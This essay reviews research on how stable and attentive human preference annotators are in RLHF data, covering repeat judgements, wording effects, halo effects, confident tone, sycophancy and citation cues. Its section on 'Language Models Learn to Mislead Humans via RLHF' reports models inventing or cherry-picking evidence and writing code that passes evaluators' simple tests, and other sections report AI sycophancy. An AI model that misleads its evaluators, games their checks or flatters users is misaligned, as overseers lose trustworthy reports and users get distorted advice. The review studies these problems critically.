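Wu argues that these results challenge the assumption that labels reflect stable preferences. But participants gave each label before the swap. Those who didn't object either didn't remember their choice well enough, didn't check the page, or didn't want to contradict it. An annotator could read both responses closely, choose the better one for a good reason, and still fail any of these tests a minute later.

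The setting made swaps easier to miss. Participants had no reason to expect deception, and they were working through 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. Someone who thinks two responses are nearly equal has little reason to remember which one they clicked. Participants may have missed swaps because their preferences were weak or because they remembered strong ones poorly, and the 9% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

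The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, because an ordinary annotation platform doesn't swap anyone's choice and the dataset keeps the original click. Wu's separate experiments deliberately reverse labels before training to test what such errors would do to a reward model. The swap result is more worrying for quality checks that rely on explanations. An annotator who clicks the wrong button by accident and is then asked to justify the choice may well defend the mistake. Showing both responses again and asking for a fresh choice would be more likely to catch it.

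## Is there a stable preference behind the label?

Annotators usually have some preference between two responses, but it is often weak enough to change when they see the pair again. Asking them to judge the same pair twice tests stability more directly than swapping their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments by the same annotator. As a result, much of the evidence comes from older survey research and from ratings of single responses.

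### Three findings from surveys and psychology

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey offers "I don't know". Anthropic's scale had no such option, and clicking near the middle meant a tie.

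People can also form a preference while answering, based on whatever considerations stand out at that moment. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people often chose one gamble over another but set a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Slovic (1995) described such preferences as constructed. They still contain information about what a person cares about, but a different question or setting can produce a different answer.

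Third, one word can mean different things to different people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. For the beef patties, the annotator who reads it as informative might choose the mayonnaise response for its extra facts, and the one who reads it as practical might prefer the teriyaki question because it leads straight to a decision. Each could make the same choice every time, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the problem.

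In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again later in reverse order. But different annotators agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Perhaps each annotator had a settled idea of what "similar" meant, but these ideas differed.

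### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests the stability of preference labels most directly. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

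| First answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Because of this gap, the study still tested its models only on pairs where the participant had called one response much better.

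Chance agreement here is also below 50%, because a participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. Participants gave that answer in 18% of the judgements the researchers kept. Someone who answered at random, with the same share of ties, would repeat an earlier choice about 41% of the time. So the ten participants did far better than chance, and some of their 24 mismatches were probably ties rather than reversals.

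Ordinary annotators might do better or worse than these participants. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, both of which should help. But how much personal detail an answer should contain is an unfamiliar question, and many people may not have a settled view on it.

Repeating each comparison once also can't show whether an annotator has a moderate preference on every pair or firm preferences on some pairs and none on the rest. Ignoring ties, an annotator who picks their favoured response with probability p each time gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8 on every pair, the annotator's repeat consistency is 68%. It would also be 68% for an annotator who has completely firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. The first annotator has constructed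 or weak preferences, and the second has mostly non-attitudes. Researchers would need at least four judgements of each pair to tell them apart, because the two patterns also predict the same results for three.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) report much higher stability. They compared 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses in reverse order. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. But each verdict was the majority vote of three people, which is steadier than one person's judgment. If each person picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. The models also ranged from GPT-4o to small open models without special training in these languages, so many of the comparisons were probably easy.

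### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types, each of which calls for different treatment:

| Type | What produces the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The demands of the task, without any view | Large swings on content that offers little to prefer | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations are salient | Answers change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
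| Measurement artefact | Confusion, misreading or misuse of the scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though possibly a weak one | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to identify these types. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare an annotator's answers to different items about the same value. None of these checks can detect an annotator who consistently applies an unintended meaning of "helpful", so the researchers also suggest interviews and statistical comparisons between groups of annotators.

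The cheapest way to check whether annotators' preferences are stable is to repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, and suggest that an annotator who matches their own earlier choices only about half the time probably has no real preferences. But an annotator with a true consistency of 68% could score anywhere from about 47% to 89% on 20 repeats, so a developer can catch annotators who answer at random only by also wrongly flagging many who don't. Repeats work much better for estimating the consistency of a whole dataset.

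### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied their checks to two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The evidence therefore covers only scores, and people might be more consistent when they compare two responses directly.

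The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

Both figures include some reasonable differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had an identical prompt and an identical response, so in the other 71 people may have given different scores to different answers. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, probably because that pool contains even more pairs with different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which may have the same cause because it is so close to the 55%.

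In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in a way that should affect the rating. One prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and its partner asked for a more graphic version with injuries. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, annotators in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases rated the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected. The paper's stricter count, which excludes these cases, is 78 of 673, or 12%.

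The clearest cases of instability come from PRISM. In 44 pairs, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified this preference as constructed because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

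These proportions describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content, because they labeled a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine a reason to prefer anything about it. This helps explain why all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group. The annotator who scored the greeting three ways may have had no view, or may have used the scale carelessly.

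### When wording changes the rating

A single researcher judged that three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

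Two of these pairs show why the type of instability matters. For the reactor pair, 24% of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, and the average rating fell from 80 to 65. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators shifted that much, but the averages were only about one point apart because the individual shifts cancelled out. Averaging over many annotators would therefore work for the app pair, but it wouldn't remove the difference in the reactor pair. The reactor pair's wording may have misled people, or they may have seen a real difference that the researcher considered irrelevant.

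### Does filtering remove noise or unusual views?

A developer could leave out inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators shifts average ratings by 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If a developer kept only the more consistent half, the average would be about 6 or 7 points higher than with all the annotators.

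The source of the 18.6% is less clear. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe drawing five annotators at a time and taking the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, or report how many verdicts change between two random draws from the full group. Some would, because chance can decide a close case when only five people are drawn.

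More importantly, the filter measures how similarly an annotator rates different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, not whether they repeat their answers. It takes the annotator's ratings of at least five prompts on one theme and divides their variation by the variation expected in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio means that the ratings within the theme are similar.

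But an annotator can have good reasons to rate prompts on the same theme differently. Suppose five prompts concern drugs, three about avoiding an overdose and two about selling to teenagers. One annotator rates them 90, 95, 90, 95 and 100. Another rates them 10, 15, 20, 90 and 95. The second annotator's ratings vary far more, but this person might give the same ratings a week later. The filter would tend to remove this person and keep the one who treats every mention of drugs as harmful.

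The results fit this explanation. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings overall (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency leads to permissive judgements, but the correlation could equally arise because permissive people make more distinctions within a theme. Age, politics, income and other traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't single out a demographic group. It could still remove a particular view of harm.

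The ratio also varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, so removing all of an annotator's labels targets the smaller source of variation. Until someone repeats the same prompts with the same annotators, it is safer to say the filter removes permissive raters than to say it removes noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

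### Rating, choosing and order

Preference reversals suggest that people might choose one response but give the other a higher score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared annotators' scores for each response, on a scale from 1 to 7, with direct choices between the responses in 500 pairs. The scores and choices agreed only 40.6% of the time.

Most mismatches were mild, though. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. The two methods favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs. Ties are common with ratings because the scale is coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A tied score is therefore weak evidence that someone has no preference.

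Bansal and colleagues don't show that the same people did both tasks, so differences between people could explain some of the mismatches. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 students rate and compare responses from 720 HH-RLHF items at different times. The students' ratings matched their own direct choices 60% of the time and contradicted them outright in only 12% of cases.

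A student's answers under two different methods matched barely more often than two students' answers under the same method. When two students compared the same pair directly, they gave the same answer 59% of the time and opposite answers 19% of the time. Each student's mismatches between methods may suggest that the method shapes the preference, but many could be ordinary changes of mind, since no student did the same task twice.

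Direct comparison doesn't always make annotators agree more. Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement with comparisons and ratings, but *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators making expert aesthetic judgements agreed more when they compared pairs. One reason may be that people use rating scales very differently. In that study, the share of scores at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

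The order of the responses seems to matter less. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% lean towards the second response, possibly because stronger models wrote it more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first response slightly more often (43% against 37%), but they also gave it higher scores when they saw it alone, so the first responses were probably better than the second. These results, like those from PreferRead, show little sign that position sways human annotators much on average. However, some annotators could favour the first response and others the second, and these habits would cancel out in the average.

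### Tiredness and distress

An annotator's judgement might also change with their mood or tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift what annotators reward, for example towards emotionally validating answers. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who compare responses.

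The argument about averaging is sound whether or not the effect exists. Suppose rested annotators choose the warmer of two answers 60% of the time, distressed annotators choose it 75% of the time, and 40% of the labels come from distressed annotators. Together, they will choose the warmer answer 66% of the time (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 75%). Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 66% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rested annotators' 60%. High agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal a change in preference that they share. A developer could test for the effect by having annotators label the same items at the start and end of a work shift.

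### Why annotators disagree with each other

Annotators can disagree because the request is unclear, because the responses are nearly equal, because someone was careless, or because they value different things. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", since several answers can be right at once. The four causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Same person asked again | What should reduce the disagreement |
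|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Same answer if the person has settled on one reading | A clearer request or definition |
| Close call | Often a different answer | An option to call it a tie |
| Carelessness | Often a different answer, even on easy pairs | Checks, or more time per item |
| Different values | Same answer | Little, even after everyone agrees on definitions |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in only 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

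Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded what seemed to have caused each split. They could record more than one cause for a pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
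| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because almost any two responses differ in length or formatting, and a reader can nearly always blame the split on such a difference. To show that length causes disagreement, the researchers would have needed to check how often pairs with *unanimous* labels also differ in length. Carelessness isn't among the ten causes, and it would be hard to spot by reading the responses, because a mistaken click doesn't change the text.

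Repeat consistency is a rough check on this conclusion. If all annotators had the same tastes, two annotators would agree as often as one annotator agrees with their own earlier choices. In the three-day repeat, people matched their own choices 68% of the time. On HH-RLHF, new labels have matched the originals 56 to 59% of the time. That leaves roughly ten points of disagreement for lasting differences between people, while the other 32 could come from individuals changing their minds. The two figures come from different tasks, and the repeat figure counts ties as mismatches, so real differences in taste may be larger. Even so, a split vote does not necessarily reflect a conflict of values.

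Close calls probably explain a good part of the instability. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could call a pair a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group had a preference and the other called a tie. *Compare without Despair* (2024) reports that when two models write very similar answers, people may favour one model on one pair of samples and the other model on the next.

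Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute disagreement more to the task than to the items. They called an item ambiguous if two students' answers were at least three points apart, and found little overlap between the items that were ambiguous in the rating task and in the comparison task. The overlap score was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items were ambiguous in both tasks. By chance it would be between 0.1 and 0.15. But with only two students per item, one changed answer can make an item look ambiguous or clear, so the overlap would be low even if some items really were harder than others.

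### Is a 75% tendency good enough?

Labels may still be useful even if they aren't stable. An annotator who picks response A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent. This annotator would contradict themselves on 37.5% of repeats, a higher rate than the ten participants showed after three days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such preferences is often defensible.

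Inconsistent answers mainly increase the number of labels needed. It takes about 16 independent judgements to distinguish a 75% tendency from coin flips with reasonable confidence, and about 400 for a 55% tendency. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so this evidence has to come from many similar pairs. Labels from people who have no preference at all make learning slower but don't push the scores in any direction, as long as those labels really are random.

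Ghafouri and colleagues object that a percentage can fail to show where the variation comes from. Suppose one annotator picks response A 75% of the time because they usually, but not always, notice accuracy first. Another picks A 95% of the time when it appears first and 55% of the time when it appears second. If the order is random, both pick A 75% of the time. If A always appears first, the second annotator's labels greatly exaggerate their preference. Developers can randomise the order, but not length or a confident tone, because these are part of the response itself.

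An annotator with no view about the content may do more harm by being consistent than by guessing. Someone who always picks the longer answer when unsure would give the same label every time, whichever answer came first, and would pass a test that repeats the same comparison.

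## Do annotators notice the content that matters for the property they judge?

Annotators usually notice when a response refuses a request or goes off topic, but they often miss errors that take effort to check. Researchers have to change the responses and see whether the judgement changes too, because repeating the same comparison can't reveal what annotators miss.

### Changing one thing at a time

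Suppose annotators are judging the accuracy of a response about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A researcher could write four versions of the response, giving the tower either eight storeys (correct) or nine (wrong) in either a cautious or a confident tone. Annotators should mark the response down when the number is wrong, whatever the tone. If the tone changes their accuracy judgements, it is acting as a surface cue.

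What a result shows also depends on the question annotators were asked. If they say which response they prefer overall and the ninth storey makes no difference to their choice, they may have missed it or thought it trivial. Asking them specifically about accuracy mostly rules out the second explanation.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions, then put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer while trying to keep its style the same. In one example, the altered answer describes the Leaning Tower of Pisa as having nine storeys and mentions sabotage as a possible cause of the lean.

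Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called a tie in 18% of judgements and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so they were right in 63% of all judgements and wrong in 19%. If annotators who missed the errors were equally likely to pick either answer, they were also right by luck in 19% of judgements and recognised the problem in about 44%.

That estimate is rough, because the model wrote the two answers separately and they differ in more than the planted errors. The task was also hard, since both answers were fluent and a wrong date rarely looks wrong. GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 78% with a detailed one, so the annotators' 77% wasn't unusually low.

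### How much do factual errors count?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave an early demonstration of the problem with models of that time, such as Falcon 40B. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

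- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A second group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so little can be concluded about them.

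The second group may have noticed factual errors even though these had only a small effect. A refusal makes a response useless, while one wrong detail in a product description may hardly matter. The workers who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Random mistakes in recording an error shrink its estimated effect, so they may explain part of the gap between the two effects.

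### Why attentive annotators miss errors

Nearly all the workers were paying attention, so carelessness doesn't explain these results well. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two responses with the same model's answer to a different request. Workers scored the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time.

But checking whether a response is on topic is much easier than checking its facts. An annotator can often tell from the first sentence that a response is off topic, whereas confirming a date may require a search, and a response can contain a dozen such claims. The HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses with broken links, which suggests that even one click can be too much effort. A false claim can also be in text that the annotator never reads.

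The attention check also showed that workers' accuracy labels measured something besides accuracy. Workers marked the misplaced responses as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A correct recipe for sloe gin is still correct under a question about something else. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick opinion of a response and let it influence their answers to specific questions, a bias psychologists call a halo effect. Some workers may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this request".

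A halo can also protect a bad response, because an annotator who likes the opening has less reason to look for mistakes further down.

Evidence from a related task suggests that saving effort plays a small part. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels an AI system suggested. They tended slightly to under-report errors, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Among the minority who answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, those who liked it less were more accurate because they let fewer errors through.

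The same experiment found little sign that annotators form a lasting impression of an AI system from its first few suggestions. A halo effect could still occur, in which an annotator's impression of one response affects how they judge its separate qualities. An annotator could start each item without a preconception and still decide too early about it.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the models' tone with hidden instructions to answer either as if they knew the topic very well or as if they were unfamiliar with it. Crowd workers marked errors as before, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

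Workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident responses and smaller for cautious ones. Workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Comparing workers and researchers on the same responses avoids much of this problem, but the researchers' own checks could also be biased, because they expected confident wording to hide errors and could see which responses were confident. Rewriting a fixed set of claims in two tones would be a cleaner test.

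Confidence also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because a confident tone may be justified in a good response. The result for factual errors is more worrying because it suggests that asking annotators directly about accuracy doesn't remove the influence of tone.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Training a model on human approval can reward it for making its mistakes hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after this training to test whether its mistakes became harder to spot.

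In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to be careful. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and at the reading speed of the PreferRead annotators, a person can read only about 550 words in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

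In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' errors, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
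| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training hardly improved the models at the tasks, but people approved their outputs more often. After one version of the training, evaluators in the reading task did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to try.

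*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the training setup. The code for the reading task cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

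When Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and complete passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that cutting text is common in practice. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it.

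The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the evidence about human judgement less. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and evaluators who were paid to be accurate still approved more wrong answers after reading the models' more persuasive arguments, whatever led the models to write them. The result applies mainly to people who don't have time to check everything, which is true of many annotators.

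### Agreement with the user

An annotator might also prefer a response because it agrees with the person who asked. Agreeing with or flattering users when the facts call for something else is called sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants and reported that preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Wen and colleagues point out that the human tests in that work used a model explicitly instructed to deceive. Those tests are evidence of what can fool people, but weaker evidence about the responses annotators normally see.

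A good response should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong in three preference datasets. A language model classified each user claim into categories such as valid, contested and invalid, and scored how far each response agreed with it. The model matched the majority verdict of human raters on 92% of a test set.

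In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table shows this gap separately for particular kinds of claim. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between two models, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
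|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation. The last two rows, which cover similar subject matter and differ only in whether the user's claim is valid, partly support this conclusion. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement shrank or reversed when the user was wrong, as it should, but in Chatbot Arena it grew slightly. Because these comparisons use existing responses, the more agreeable response may also have been better written or more detailed.

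Experiments with users show a clearer preference for agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, both for hypothetical situations and in live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

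The people who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. This suggests that the wording of the question matters a good deal. Asking "Which would you rather keep talking to?" could favour the sycophantic AI, while asking "Which gave more useful advice?" would not.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini that differed only in their hidden instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a test of whether it kept to the truth when a simulated user pushed it towards a wrong answer. The model without special instructions scored 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version scored 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its feedback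 on emails they had written. Those who used the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying than people found the other versions.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on a separate set of factual questions, while participants discussed matters such as a four-day working week, which have no agreed answer. The result therefore doesn't show that people rate correct answers below incorrect ones. The instructions also changed both how often and how the model disagreed, and participants may have disliked the manner more than the content. Making the model more sycophantic than usual didn't significantly raise its ratings.

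These participants were users with a stake in the conversation. Annotators may care less about agreement when they judge replies to someone else's message than when they judge replies to their own, as in HH-RLHF.

### Overall preference and separate qualities

Stories have no answer key, but researchers can ask annotators about several qualities separately and see how these relate to the overall choice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. They picked a winner on each of five qualities and an overall favourite, and ties were not allowed.

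Twenty of the pairs set DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, against the related DeepSeek-V3.

| Judgement | Choices for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| Provokes emotion | 61.4% |
| Narrative complexity | 58.6% |
| Empathy | 52.9% |
| Authenticity | 47.9% |
| Engagement | 39.3% |
| Overall preference | 42.9% |

R1 was ahead on three of the five qualities but lost overall. With so few pairs, every figure except the one for emotion is compatible with an even split. The table still illustrates how an overall preference label could mislead a developer who wanted to know which model writes more moving stories.

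The students hardly agreed with one another. Alpha was 0.04 for the overall preference and averaged 0.07 across all six judgements. The study attributes this to different priorities, with some students caring most about engagement and others weighing several qualities. As evidence, it reports that most students' overall choices closely followed their own judgements on at least one quality.

But a halo effect would produce the same pattern. Each student made all six choices about a pair on the same page, so someone who preferred one story overall could have picked it for engagement and authenticity too. Different priorities also can't explain why the students disagreed about the qualities themselves. Even for empathy, where they agreed most, alpha was only 0.19. The study mentions three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but seven people choosing at random would agree on about one pair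 in 60. To tell priorities from halo effects, researchers could have one group judge the qualities and another choose a favourite, as Hosking and colleagues did.

Annotators also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences overall (correlation −0.59). They may have been responding to a surface cue, or shorter sentences may have been part of what made the stories better.

### Citations and expert annotators

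Citations are a useful test because a response can look well supported without being so. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses more than 12,000 votes from a public website where people compare answers from models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. *SciArena* (2025) applied a similar check to votes from 102 researchers, who had published at least two peer-reviewed papers each and completed an hour of training.

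Both studies added citations to the Bradley–Terry formula. A positive coefficient means that responses with more of that kind of citation won more often.

| Citations | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant | +0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting |
| Contradicting | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant |

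In Search Arena, a response with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival would win about 57% of the time, all else being equal, and the same is true of irrelevant citations. The public voters seem to have rewarded citations whether or not those citations supported the claims. The researchers favoured supporting citations and marked down irrelevant ones, which is some of the best evidence that labels can follow the relevant content.

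The researchers' votes were also reliable in other ways. When they judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, compared with 68% in the three-day repeat of ChatGPT comparisons. Two experts in similar fields agreed 82% of the time. Training, expertise and familiar questions may all have helped, but the study can't separate their effects. A scientific topic doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform for scientific questions, the number of citations almost decided the vote on literature reviews when one response had many more than the other.

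In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed expert preferences in 12,249 SciArena votes and 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators from the ResearchQA dataset. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The figures below are the changes, in percentage points, in a response's chance of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

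| Feature of the response | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

The negative effect of total citations may be compatible with SciArena's own small positive one. When the variety of sources stays the same, extra citations mostly repeat papers already cited, which readers may find tedious.

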